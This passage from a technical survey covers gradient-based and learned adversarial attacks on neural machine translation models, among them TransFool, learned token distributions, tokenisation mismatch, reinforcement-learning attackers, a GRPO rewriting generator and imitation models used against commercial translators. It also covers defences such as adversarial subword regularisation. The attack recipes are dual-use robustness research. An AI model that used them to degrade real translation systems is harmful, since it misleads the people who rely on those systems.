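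Sadrizadeh and colleagues also ran TransFool with the translation model's embeddings in place of the language model's, after tuning it to reach a similar success rate. It succeeded for 68% of sentences, but similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and perplexity rose from 177 to 193. The language model's embeddings therefore make the edits better, but they can't explain why TransFool succeeds so much more often than *Seq2Sick*. The rule against repeats and the different loss may each be part of the reason.

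### Transfer to another model

TransFool's sentences also work in black-box attacks, against models whose gradients the attacker can't compute. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked mBART50 using gradients from Marian, the success rates were higher than when they used mBART50's own gradients.

| Translation from English to | Gradients from mBART50 | Gradients from Marian |
|---|---|---|
| French | 61% | 70% |
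| German | 63% | 67% |
| Chinese | 58% | 63% |

This doesn't mean that Marian's gradients are better, since the transferred attack also made larger changes. For French, it changed 17% of the tokens and had a perplexity of 175, compared with 11% and 121 for the direct attack. The reason may be that Sadrizadeh and colleagues had tuned the settings on Marian.

The two models don't need to share a target language. The attack used gradients from an English-to-German Marian model and succeeded for 61% of sentences against the English-to-French Marian model and 62% against mBART50, with about 24 test translations per sentence. This may work partly because the edits disrupt the processing of the English, which both models have to do. Repeated testing also helps, because the attacker keeps producing new sentences until the target model fails on one.

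### Learning a distribution over tokens

In *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023), Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues learn a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for each position and then draw sentences from it, instead of using projection. The idea comes from an attack on text classifiers in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021).

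The attacker stores a score $P_{i,j}$ for every position $i$ and token $j$. At the start, the original tokens have positive scores and all others have zero, so the original sentence is the most likely one. Drawing a token is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth substitute, the Gumbel-Softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((P_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((P_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/\tau\right)}$$

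Each $g_{i,j}$ is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Taking the token with the highest sum of score and noise would give an exact sample from the softmax of the scores. The formula replaces this choice with a set of weights, and a lower temperature $\tau$ puts more of the weight on a single token. For two tokens whose scores plus noise are 2.3 and 1.9, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$.

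The translation model receives the weighted mixture of embeddings, and the backward pass produces a gradient for the scores. The loss again combines damage to the translation with similarity to the original, but the similarity term now compares the language model's contextual token vectors and gives rare tokens more weight. The two models share a tokeniser, so the same weights can mix either model's embeddings and the attack needs no linking layer.

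Sadrizadeh and colleagues updated the scores 100 times, using five random draws each time. They then sampled 100 real sentences from the final distribution and kept the one whose translation had the lowest BLEU score. Against the English-to-French Marian model, the attack succeeded on 71.8% of sentences, with 12% of tokens changed, a similarity of 0.85 and a perplexity of 229. The test sentences were different from TransFool's, but kNN and *Seq2Sick* each performed almost the same on both sets, so this attack and TransFool seem about equally strong. This attack's higher perplexity is consistent with its lack of a separate fluency term.

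In one example, the attack changed "working group" to "working Players", and the German translation left the group's whole name in English. The method depends on how well its language model fits the text. On passages from books, which differ from the Wikipedia articles in the model's training data, similarity fell to 0.79 and perplexity rose to 377.

The attacker can reuse the learned distribution against another model. Samples from a distribution learned on Marian succeeded against mBART50 for 66% of sentences translated into French and 62% of those translated into German, with 100 test translations each. The direct attack on mBART50 reached 65% for French and 66% for German.

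Wu and colleagues use the same kind of distribution to stop a model from translating a chosen word, but add rules for converting the result back to text. At each position, they accept the most probable token only if it matches the original in whether it has a capital letter and whether it carries the marker for a word that continues in the next token. If no token qualifies, they keep the original. They use fresh noise for each attempt, so the attempts differ.

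### Computation and errors on the way back

| Attack | Gradients per sentence | Test translations | Return to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seq2Sick* | one per iteration | at the end | nearest translation embedding, at every iteration |
| TransFool | up to 500 | about 27 | nearest language-model embedding, kept if the sentence is new |
| Learned distribution | 500, in 100 batches of five | 100 | random draws after the optimisation |

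TransFool uses as many gradients at its limit as the learned distribution does. The learned distribution is faster, taking under 8 seconds per sentence compared with 26 for TransFool, because a graphics processor can handle the five draws in a batch together.

Cheng and colleagues call the projection the bottleneck of *Seq2Sick* because it compares every vector with the whole vocabulary. The comparison takes as many multiplications as scoring every single-token edit from one gradient, which is a modest number on current hardware. The bottleneck would matter more with a vocabulary of millions of words, such as the one in an earlier attack on classifiers that Cheng and colleagues discuss.

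The three methods lose accuracy in different places. *Seq2Sick* introduces error at every iteration, but it computes the next gradient on real text and can recover. TransFool may move its vectors for many steps before a new sentence appears, and it then chooses tokens by their similarity in the language model's space. Two tokens that are close there can be far apart for the translation model, so the projection may undo the intended effect of the gradient step. Because TransFool translates each new sentence, these errors slow the attack and make it miss some adversarial examples, but they don't produce false successes.

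An attack that learns a distribution over tokens optimises mixtures of them, which can affect the model differently from real tokens. For example, a blend of "green" and "grey" may mislead the model when neither word does so alone. The attack also samples each position separately, so if only certain pairs of words work together, many samples will combine the wrong ones. Drawing 100 samples largely makes up for this. If 5% of samples succeed, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

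### Later attacks

Rounding is less of a problem in the attack that Sadrizadeh and colleagues published in November 2024, which hides a sentence behind one inserted word. The attack starts from a random token and moves only that token's vector. At each iteration it finds the 20 nearest tokens, uses GPT-2 to pick the one that makes the text most natural, and translates the result. In the published pseudo-code the vector can keep moving between real embeddings, much as in the plan that failed on Gigaword, but the attacker rounds only one word instead of a whole sentence and has up to 100 iterations to find a token that works. Allowing more iterations hardly raised the success rate.

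Sadrizadeh and colleagues compared this attack with one by Wallace and colleagues, which picks the token using a first-order estimate and was adapted to search separately for each sentence. The two attacks' average success rates differed by at most two percentage points on each of the three models, so moving through embedding space had no clear advantage over ranking edits in finding a word that works. It did produce more natural text, with an average perplexity of 105 instead of 194 for Marian into French, but an attacker who ranks edits could also make the text more natural by letting a language model choose from a shortlist.

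No new embedding-space attack on a translation model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, by Kalikman and colleagues, returned to ranking edits because, they argue, embedding-space methods give little control over individual substitutions. After their search changes a position, it cannot change that position again for two iterations, a rule meant to stop it from cycling through the same edits.

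Their results also show that text with low perplexity can still be ungrammatical. One version of the method first makes a text hard to translate, which can leave nonsense such as "bone sensitive shopping duo", and then runs a second search that only lowers perplexity. The finished texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, slightly lower than the originals' 69.3, but human raters gave them 2.4 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.0 for the originals.

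## What goes wrong when an edit changes the tokenisation

A gradient attack on a subword model scores sequences of tokens, but the attacker submits text. The translation system splits that text into tokens again, and the result can differ from the sequence the attacker scored. Zou and colleagues base their second objection on this mismatch. It is separate from approximation error, because even an attacker who knew the exact effect of a token swap could be wrong about the translation if the deployed model received different tokens.

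### A toy tokeniser

A BPE tokeniser splits a word into characters and then applies its merges in the order in which it learned them. Suppose a very small one has learned these six:

1. l + o
2. lo + w
3. e + r
4. low + er
5. e + s
6. es + t

The tokeniser starts with the five letters of "lower". It joins "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low", then "e" and "r" into "er". The fourth merge joins "low" and "er", so the model receives the single token "lower".

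If the w changes to a v, the first and third merges still apply but the second and fourth don't, so "lover" is split into lo, v and er. One token becomes three, and every later word moves two places to the right. No single embedding swap represents this edit. The attacker's table of estimates has an entry for each token that could replace "lower", but none for a sequence of three.

An edit can also merge two tokens into one. The tokeniser splits "lowest" into `low` and `est`. Suppose replacing `est` with `er` has the highest estimate. That estimate is for `low` followed by `er`, but the edited text contains "lower", which the model reads as one token, and the attacker never scored that input. The model also had no chance to learn what `low` followed by `er` means within a word, because the tokeniser always merged the two in the training data.

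Many swaps produce the tokens the attacker intended. For example, replacing low with lo in "lowest" gives "loest", which the tokeniser splits into lo and est. When a swap does cause a mismatch, it affects only the tokens of the edited word, unless it adds or removes a space. This is because, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*, BPE tokens don't cross the spaces between words, so a given word always gets the same tokens.

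### Which edits are affected

In a word-level model, swapping one vocabulary word for another is safe because each word is a token. Misspellings are harder. Michel and colleagues tested an attack that swaps neighbouring letters inside a word and requires the result to be outside the vocabulary. The model receives the same "unknown" token whichever letters the attacker swaps, so the gradient can help choose the word but not the misspelling. The misspelling can still affect the output, because when the model produces an unknown token in the translation, their system replaces it with the source word that received the most attention, which may be the misspelt one.

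The character-level models of Ebrahimi and colleagues don't have this problem because no tokeniser regroups the letters after an edit, even an insertion or a deletion. Replacing a letter swaps one input symbol for another, so the model receives exactly the input the attacker scored.

In subword models, a token swap sometimes survives retokenisation and sometimes doesn't. One reason is that the vocabulary contains both pieces that start a word and pieces that continue one. In an example from Sadrizadeh and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour attack changed "The most eager is Oregon" to "Theve eager is Oregon", and the French translation copied "Theve". The attack seems to have replaced "most" with the continuation piece "ve", which then attached to "The". The tokeniser splits "Theve" according to its merges, which may not put a boundary after "The". *Seq2Sick* changed "enlisting" in the same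 sentence to "chooseing", which may or may not be tokenised as "choose" and "ing".

Character edits are the hardest case for subword models, because these models have no input for single letters and so no gradient for them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. Their tokeniser leaves "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". They conclude that earlier white-box character attacks work only on models that take characters as input.

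### What Michel and colleagues did

Michel and colleagues left edits that change the tokenisation out of the derivation of their attack, but not out of their experiments. They derived the attack for word-based models, and a footnote calls the changes in subword segmentation "an interesting challenge that is beyond the scope of the current work". When they attacked subword models, they chose the edits on the original tokens, joined the edited tokens into text and split the text again before translating it. They therefore measured the damage on the tokens that the model receives, but did not solve the problem of estimating it correctly. Michel (2021) kept both the footnote and this procedure in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*.

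Their results therefore give a rough idea of how much the mismatch weakens an attack. The table shows the percentage by which three substitutions per sentence lowered chrF, averaged over translation from Czech, German and French into English.

| Attack | Transformer, words | Transformer, subwords | LSTM, words | LSTM, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any replacement | 25.0 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
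| Nearest neighbours | 19.8 | 18.7 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Swapped letters | 22.2 | 17.7 | 24.2 | 19.2 |

The attacks in the first two rows do about as much damage to subword models as to word-level models. The differences are about one point at most, and on the LSTM the subword model suffers more. This suggests that new token boundaries don't regularly ruin token swaps, since that would make the attacks clearly weaker on subword models. Swapped letters do 4 to 5 points less damage to subword models. Poor estimates may be part of the reason, since a misspelt piece has no embedding of its own to score. But the drop would probably be smaller even with perfect estimates, because a subword model still receives some recognisable pieces of a misspelt word, while a word-level model loses the whole word.

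Zou and colleagues' own results also suggest that the subword model, in which edits can change the tokenisation, was if anything easier to attack than the word-level model. With a fifth of the tokens edited, their gradient-search baseline lowered the BLEU score of a word-level Chinese-to-English Transformer from 41.16 to 33.46, a drop of 19%, the same as for the subword model. Human raters judged the edited sentences closer to the originals for the subword model (3.88 out of 5 for similarity) than for the word-level model (3.23).

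The trained attacker that Zou and colleagues prefer also edits a sentence in its original tokenisation, so it too may choose tokens that the model never receives. During training, however, Zou and colleagues re-tokenise the edited sentence before translating it and computing the reward, so the attacker can learn to avoid edits that lose their effect. A gradient doesn't provide this feedback, but a gradient-based attacker can get it by translating the edited text.

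### A wrong ranking and a wrong result

A mismatch can make the attacker rank the candidates badly, so that the search picks a weaker edit or misses a good one. If the attacker then translates the actual text, the reported damage is still real, and the only error is that the model looks more robust than it is. If the attacker instead measures success on the edited tokens without turning them into text, the report may include attacks that nobody could carry out by typing.

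Zou and colleagues' objection concerns the surrogate loss, which ranks candidates. It doesn't invalidate results measured on re-tokenised text.

In TransFool's published pseudo-code, the search translates directly from the projected embeddings, without converting them to text and re-tokenising it. The search can therefore stop at a sentence that succeeds as tokens but fails as text, or reject one that would have succeeded as text. Sadrizadeh and colleagues computed their results after re-tokenisation, so false successes in the search count as failures in the reported results. They mention a "small chance" that the tokens change but give no rate. The search also aims for a larger drop in BLEU than the evaluation requires, so a sentence that loses a little of its effect in re-tokenisation can still count as a success.

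Results measured on tokens alone could be badly wrong, because an optimiser will exploit a model's weakness to unusual token sequences. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, then searched for ways to split each question into tokens that would make a wrong answer more probable than the right one. Accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, although the text was unchanged. An attacker who measured success on tokens would count each of those wrong answers as a successful attack, but they would all disappear after re-tokenisation.

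Questions about letters are probably more sensitive to token boundaries than translation is. Still, a search that maximises the loss over token sequences may favour sequences the model has never seen, such as "low" followed by "er". Re-tokenisation removes these sequences, so mismatches may be more common among the highest-ranked candidates than among randomly chosen swaps.

### Searching over pieces of words

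Liu and colleagues measured how often the tokens change and how much this matters, but in classifiers rather than translation models. Their three-step attack edits characters by swapping pieces of words.

1. It ranks the words of the text by the size of the gradient at each word, averaged over its tokens.
2. It splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, even if the tokeniser would leave the word whole. The first piece is the longest vocabulary entry it can find in the first half of the word, and the last piece is the longest in the second half.
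3. It replaces only the middle pieces. It learns a distribution over the vocabulary with the Gumbel-Softmax, while penalties keep the new piece close to the old one in length and appearance.

For example, splitting "dallas" into da, ll and as lets the attack replace ll with 11. Liu and colleagues judged how alike tokens look by drawing each one in Helvetica and using an image-recognition network to compare the pictures.

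The long outer pieces are meant to prevent mismatches. A tokeniser regroups letters only if the new group is in its vocabulary, and long groups rarely are. The vocabulary in the experiments contains 438 of the 676 possible two-letter continuation pieces, but only 1,438 of the 17,576 with three letters and 1,573 of the 456,976 with four. A long outer piece is therefore unlikely to merge with a letter from the middle.

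The tokeniser split 31.2% of the edited words differently from the way the attack had. In one case, the attack chose the tokens bo, sl and on, but the classifier received bos and lon. Only 3% of attacks failed for this reason. If the two percentages refer to comparable totals, about one mismatch in ten made the attack fail. Liu and colleagues attribute 35% of all failures to changed tokens and 65% to poor optimisation.

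On news stories, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2% with about six queries per text. A black-box attack that misspells important words lowered it to 23.7% with 319 queries. In one story, changing "economy" to "econ0my" and altering one other word switched the classifier's label from Business to Sci/Tech. Human judges still labelled 81% of the edited stories correctly, compared with 90% of the originals.

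The low failure rate may not carry over to translation. The attack on sentence classifiers had to change only one label, and it kept optimising until a wrong label led the right one by 7 in the logits, a wide enough margin that the attack can still work after some changes to the tokens. An untargeted attack on a translation model has a similarly easy goal, since many different outputs would count as damage. An attack that needs one particular word in the output has much less room for error. Nobody seems to have published a mismatch rate for any gradient attack on a translation model, although an attacker could measure one by re-tokenising the edited sentences and comparing the tokens.

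### How sensitive models are to token boundaries

How much a mismatch matters depends on whether a model treats two tokenisations of the same text alike. If a model responded identically to "low" followed by "er" and to "lower", the attacker's estimate would be equally good for both. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 by giving language models ordinary text split into unusual tokens. An attack involves the same difference in reverse, because the attacker scores the unusual tokens and the deployed model reads the standard ones.

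Zheng and colleagues split the tokens of English prompts at random and tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When they made every character its own token, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

English is an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Random tokenisations lowered performance by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Longer inputs don't explain the loss, most of which remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only tokenisations within 5% of the standard length. Larger models lost a little less. On mathematical word problems, the loss was 21% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 16% for one with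 14 billion.

One of their experiments comes close to testing translation, though they didn't test it directly. They turned sentences into vectors, using the model's last internal state, and looked for the nearest vector among sentences in another language. All three models were worse at finding the correct translation when the tokenisation was unusual. High-resource European languages had the best results with standard tokens and the largest drops with unusual ones. The drops were smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

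These studies re-split the whole prompt, whereas a mismatch in an attack usually affects a word or two, so the typical effect on a translation should be smaller. That fits the low failure rate Liu and colleagues found. But the averages describe random tokenisations, and they can understate the effect of deliberately chosen ones. Steger and colleagues found that, for the same fine-tuned Llama model, random tokenisations lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points and deliberately chosen ones lowered it by 88.

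It is also unclear how a dedicated translation model would compare. Zheng and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining don't produce fluent text after an unusually tokenised prompt. They seem to treat the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them, producing words such as "hoome" and "haviin". Models became robust with instruction tuning, and experiments on the training procedure suggested that the separation between instruction and response was the main reason. A translation model has no instruction tuning, but it handles its input in an encoder and its output in a decoder, and this separation may give it some of the same protection.

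### Remedies for the attacker

The most direct remedy is to re-tokenise each candidate before scoring it. An attacker who already computes the true loss for a shortlist, as Wallace and colleagues do, needs no extra passes through the model, because joining and re-splitting the sentences is ordinary string processing. An attacker who relied only on the estimates would have to add a forward pass for each candidate. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) makes this complaint about gradient-guided prompt searches, which evaluate every candidate at every location.

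Re-tokenising between edits also limits the damage in a greedy search. If the attacker changes "lowest" to "lower", the next gradient should be computed on the sentence with the single token "lower" rather than the two tokens "low" and "er". The search needs a new gradient at that point anyway. Embedding-space attacks can't re-tokenise as easily because they keep one vector per original position, and the vectors would no longer match the positions if the number of tokens changed.

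Neither measure helps with "lover", which never reaches the shortlist. An attacker can instead use the gradient only to choose the word, as Liu and colleagues do in their first step, and then test misspellings directly. A five-letter word has 125 single-letter replacements from the English alphabet, so testing them all takes 125 forward passes. This is practical for a few words but gives up the gradient's main advantage.

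The attacker can also discard every candidate whose tokens change when they are converted to text and back. This test takes no passes through the model, and it ensures that the model receives the same tokens that were scored. But it also discards attacks that would have worked. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, such a filter would have thrown out nearly a third of the edited words to prevent failures in 3% of attacks. Re-scoring those words instead would have kept most of them. The filter makes more sense when the attacker has plenty of candidates or can't spare the model passes needed to test them.

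The attacker can also allow only tokens that are complete words, as Kalikman and colleagues do in their 2026 difficulty search. When the edited text is tokenised again, a complete word that replaced another nearly always becomes the same token. But this restriction rules out misspellings and every word that the tokeniser splits, including many rare words and long compounds. In some languages it would leave almost no tokens to choose from. Ghosh and Jyothi found that the Qwen3-8B tokeniser splits Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages almost into single characters.

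### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model would remove most of the problem. It reads text as the bytes computers store, with no merges. An English letter is one byte, so "lower" is always five tokens, and changing the w to a v replaces one of them. The gradient has an entry for every such typo, as it did in the character-level models of 2018. Text outside plain English still needs some care because a letter such as "ê" takes two bytes, and changing only one of them may produce a sequence that isn't valid text.

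Using bytes as tokens shrinks the vocabulary to 256 entries but makes the sequences longer. If an average token covers five bytes, a 20-token sentence becomes 100 bytes long. The table of estimates then has 25,600 entries instead of 600,000, but each forward and backward pass processes five times as many positions. Insertions and deletions still shift everything after them. Only the developer can choose this remedy, because an attacker has to work with whatever tokeniser the deployed system uses.

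### Training on many tokenisations

Developers who keep subword tokens can train the model to depend less on where the boundaries fall. Ordinary subword regularisation trains on alternative tokenisations drawn from a unigram model, which favours pieces that are common in the training text. In *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Park, Sung and colleagues (2020) instead use the gradient, as an attacker would, to choose the tokenisation predicted to hurt the translation most.

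To compare tokenisations with different numbers of pieces, they average the embeddings of the pieces in each word. If $\bar e_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar e_{\text{new}}$ are the averages for the standard and alternative tokenisations, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the standard pieces, the estimate is

$$\bar g \cdot (\bar e_{\text{new}} - \bar e_{\text{old}})$$

Park and colleagues apply this to different tokenisations of an unchanged word, but the same formula could give an attacker a score for "lover". Suppose that lower has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.4, −0.2). If lo, v and er have the embeddings (2, −0.4), (1.5, −1.5) and (1, 0.4), their average is (1.5, −0.5). The difference is (0.5, −0.5), and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. (Park and colleagues also scale the vectors to length 1, which this example leaves out.)

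The score is crude because an average ignores the order of the pieces, so er, v, lo would get the same 0.3. It also ignores the shift in the positions of later words. Park and colleagues judge the estimate by how well the trained models translate and don't report how accurately it ranks tokenisations. An attacker could use it to shortlist misspellings, but would have to check them with forward passes.

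It worked well as a training method. During training, the program re-splits randomly chosen words in both the source and the target sentence. For Czech to English, the BLEU score on ordinary text was 28.9 with standard training, 30.5 with random tokenisations and 32.1 with adversarial ones. Park and colleagues also added random typos to French text by dropping, replacing or inserting letters. The columns give the probability of a typo in each word, and the scores are BLEU for translation into English.

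| Training | No typos | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenisation | 37.9 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Random tokenisations | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| Adversarial tokenisations | 38.5 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

The models were not trained on deliberately added misspellings, so the improvement must come from practice with unfamiliar pieces. In one test sentence, a typo turned "fenêtres" (windows) into "fenêpres", which the tokeniser split into f, en, ê, pre and s. The standard model translated the phrase as "small chicks", the model trained on random tokenisations as "small fentress", and the adversarially trained model as "small windows". The typos in this test were random, and an attacker who chose them by their effect on the translation would presumably do more damage.

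More recent work on language models gives mixed results. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama model on random tokenisations, drawn evenly from all those with a set number of splits. Adversarial tokenisations then lowered its accuracy only to 69.6%, compared with 6.1% without this training. The training didn't reduce accuracy with standard tokens, and the trained model takes no more computation to run.

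Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using 30 tokenisations of each, and tested it in all the languages in their study. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with standard tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative loss from random tokens barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, although they present the result as a gain in robustness. Training on the standard tokenisation repeated 30 times gave most of the same improvement, reaching 81.2% with standard tokens and 73.7% with random ones. Their training set had only 1,116 questions, compared with 10,000 in Steger and colleagues' experiment, which may partly explain why the training changed so little.

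## Attacks that avoid a gradient search on the target model

A gradient search has to be run from scratch for every sentence and requires the target model's parameters. Attackers can avoid one or both of these requirements by training a network to make the edits, searching on a different model, or predicting gradients instead of computing them.

### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues train an attacker, which they call the agent, to go through a sentence and decide which tokens to replace. Each replacement comes from a list of at most 12 tokens with similar embeddings. The choice from this list is random during training and always the nearest token afterwards, so the agent learns only where to edit.

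A second network, the discriminator, is meant to protect the meaning. It reads the edited source and the reference translation and estimates the probability $p_t$ that the two belong together. If it decides that they don't, the agent earns nothing more from that sentence. Otherwise the reward for the decision at token $t$ of an $n$-token sentence is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p_t & \text{if } t < n \\ 0.5\,p_n + 10\,d & \text{if } t = n \end{cases} \qquad d = \frac{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}} - \text{BLEU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}}}$$

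Suppose the edits lower BLEU from 40 to 30. Then $d$ is 0.25, and the agent receives a reward of 2.5 for the damage. If the discriminator's probability is 0.6 at each of 20 tokens, the agent receives another 6 for keeping the sentence plausible. It could receive that 6 without editing anything, so an edit increases the total reward only if it adds more for damage than it loses in plausibility.

The program re-tokenises the edited text before translating it. Because $d$ comes from a finished translation, the reward also avoids the gap between the teacher-forced loss and the actual translation. The backward pass runs only through the agent, so BLEU doesn't need a gradient. Training makes a decision more likely if its reward was higher than the critic, a third component, had predicted.

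The discriminator protects meaning only indirectly. Its negative examples are sentences that the current agent has edited, including those whose meaning survived, so it learns to detect the agent's edits in general. The agent and the discriminator train in turn until the discriminator's accuracy has stayed at or below 52%, barely better than guessing, for 15 rounds.

Zou and colleagues compared the agent with a gradient search that chose from the same lists of replacements and edited 20% of the tokens. They divided the relative drop in BLEU by the amount of change to the source, measured in characters, so a higher number means more damage for the same amount of editing. Human raters scored the similarity of the edited and original sentences from 0 to 5. Gradient search comes first in each pair.

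| Target model | Damage per amount of change | Human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English Transformer, words | 0.746 / 0.952 | 3.23 / 3.73 |
| Chinese–English Transformer, subwords | 1.094 / 1.009 | 3.88 / 3.79 |
| Chinese–English recurrent, subwords | 1.102 / 1.059 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| English–German Transformer, subwords | 2.665 / 2.688 | 3.69 / 3.79 |
| English–German recurrent, subwords | 1.966 / 2.037 | 3.81 / 3.95 |
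| English–French Transformer, subwords | 1.982 / 1.907 | 3.74 / 3.78 |
| English–French recurrent, subwords | 1.818 / 2.009 | 3.80 / 3.87 |

On subword models, the two attacks perform about equally well. The agent has a large advantage only on the word-level model, where changed tokenisation is least likely to be the cause.

One example shows the agent at its best. The source sentence describes 40 million voters choosing the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic from 16 candidates. Gradient search edited 40% of the tokens, changing 16 candidates to 6 and the president to a foreign minister. These edits changed the sentence's meaning, so a different translation was to be expected. The agent's edits included writing "fifth" and "seventh" with digits instead of Chinese numerals, and the English output then had the voters electing "five presidents of France and seven presidents of the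 republic".

The agent gives the attacker less control than a gradient search does. A gradient attacker can do more damage immediately by doubling the share of edited tokens. On the Chinese–English subword Transformer, this lowered BLEU from 35.52 to 28.18 and the similarity score to 2.90. The agent has to be retrained to change its balance between doing damage and preserving meaning, or to pursue a new goal, such as removing a particular word from the translation.

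### When the training pays off

Let $T$ be the time spent on training, $s$ the time a gradient search takes per sentence and $a$ the time the trained attacker takes. Training saves time overall once the number of sentences exceeds

$$N = \frac{T}{s - a}$$

The agent trains for 30 hours, so $T$ is 108,000 seconds. The values of $s$ below are times that Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured, and $a$ is treated as zero because the agent is so fast. The agent makes up for its training time after about 74,500 sentences compared with the nearest-neighbour attack, which takes 1.45 seconds per sentence, and after about 4,100 compared with TransFool, which takes 26.45 seconds.

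However, the searches ran on a much faster graphics card than the training. If the nearest-neighbour search took ten times as long on the older card used for training, the threshold would drop to about 7,400 sentences.

An attacker with several targets may need to train only one agent. Zou and colleagues used agents trained against recurrent models to attack Transformers, and the reverse. In three of six cases, the transferred agent lowered BLEU more than the agent trained against the target itself. For the English–German recurrent model, the drop was 8.2 points with the transferred agent and 4.1 with its own. This suggests that much of what an agent learns also applies to other models. It may mostly learn which kinds of word are hard to translate.

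### Copying a gradient attack

A network can also learn directly from a gradient search. *White-to-Black* does this for the toxicity classifier mentioned earlier, which reads text as characters. It ran *HotFlip* on each of 13,815 toxic comments until the predicted probability of toxicity fell below 15%. Every character flip became a training example, with the sentence before the flip as the input and the position and new character as the output. The trained network proposes a flip in 12 milliseconds on a 1080 Ti, without running the classifier or computing a gradient.

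The best version of the trained network learned from the slower HotFlip+. It needed 5.05 flips on average to change the classifier's decision, compared with 3.2 for HotFlip+ and 4.6 for ordinary *HotFlip* with a beam width of five. At the speeds reported in *White-to-Black*, one attack takes about 0.06 seconds with the trained network, 6.5 seconds with HotFlip+ and 1.2 seconds with the ordinary search.

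But making the training data was slow, since 13,815 searches at 6.5 seconds each take about 25 hours. The formula gives a threshold of about 13,900 new sentences if the alternative is HotFlip+, and about 80,000 if it is the ordinary search, which also needs slightly fewer flips than the network. Both thresholds are slightly low because they leave out the time to train the network and the extra flips needed to push the probability down to 15%.

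Training a model to copy a search takes one full search per training sentence, so it cannot save computation overall until the attacker has at least as many new sentences to attack as the training data contains. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit, but it has to find good edits by trial and error.

### Rewriting the whole sentence

The generator that Zogaj and colleagues published in September 2026 isn't limited to swapping tokens. They start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and instruct it to rewrite an English text so that it becomes harder to translate. For each text, the model writes a group of versions. If version $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

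$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no critic, unlike the method of Zou and colleagues, because it compares each version with the other versions.

Two models, NLLB and a Helsinki model, translate both the original and the rewrite into Italian. CometKiwi, a network that estimates translation quality without a reference, scores the translations from 0 to 1. The main part of the reward is five times the drop in score from the original to the rewrite, capped at 2, so a drop of 0.15 gives 0.75. Smaller terms reward good grammar and similar length and meaning.

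The average score fell from 0.63 to 0.48 on the training texts, which came from the 2025 WMT translation competition. Without training, the same language model given the same instruction produced an average of 0.64, so prompting alone did not lower the score. On the 2024 texts, which the generator had never seen, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

Ten native German speakers also rated 50 of the texts and NLLB's German translations of them, although training had used only Italian. On a scale of 1 to 100, ratings of translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3. Ratings of the English fell much less, from 67.1 to 60.0 for naturalness and from 69.8 to 67.1 for grammaticality.

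The generator returns ordinary text, and its reward is computed from translations of that text, so re-tokenisation can't invalidate its edits. But the edits aren't small, and they lose some of the meaning. The meaning term in the reward is the same for any rewrite above a similarity of 0.70, because an earlier version that gave more reward for closer matches led the generator to change almost nothing. A typical result turns "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool" into "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked". That is a fair test of how well a system translates slang, but it doesn't show that a tiny edit can break a translation.

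Training also has to stop at the right point. Zogaj and colleagues chose the model from step 2,000. By step 3,000, the Guinness text had become the word "high-five" repeated, which earned a high reward for difficulty because its Italian translation scored very badly. They say the training is needed only once but don't report how long it took, so readers can't work out how many texts would justify it.

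### Imitating the target

An attacker with only black-box access can't compute the target model's gradients, however much compute is available. Wallace and colleagues got around this in 2020 by training their own translation model on the outputs of a commercial system. They then ran an ordinary gradient search on the imitation and tried the resulting sentences on the commercial system. TransFool similarly attacks mBART50 with sentences generated using Marian's gradients, but Marian was never trained to imitate mBART50.

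For English to German, the imitations scored within 0.6 BLEU of the systems from Google, Bing and Systran. An attack that tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite worked on most sentences against the imitations, but few of those successes carried over to the commercial systems.

| System | Success on the imitation | Share that also worked on the real system | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
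| Google | 87.5% | 22% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23% | 18% |

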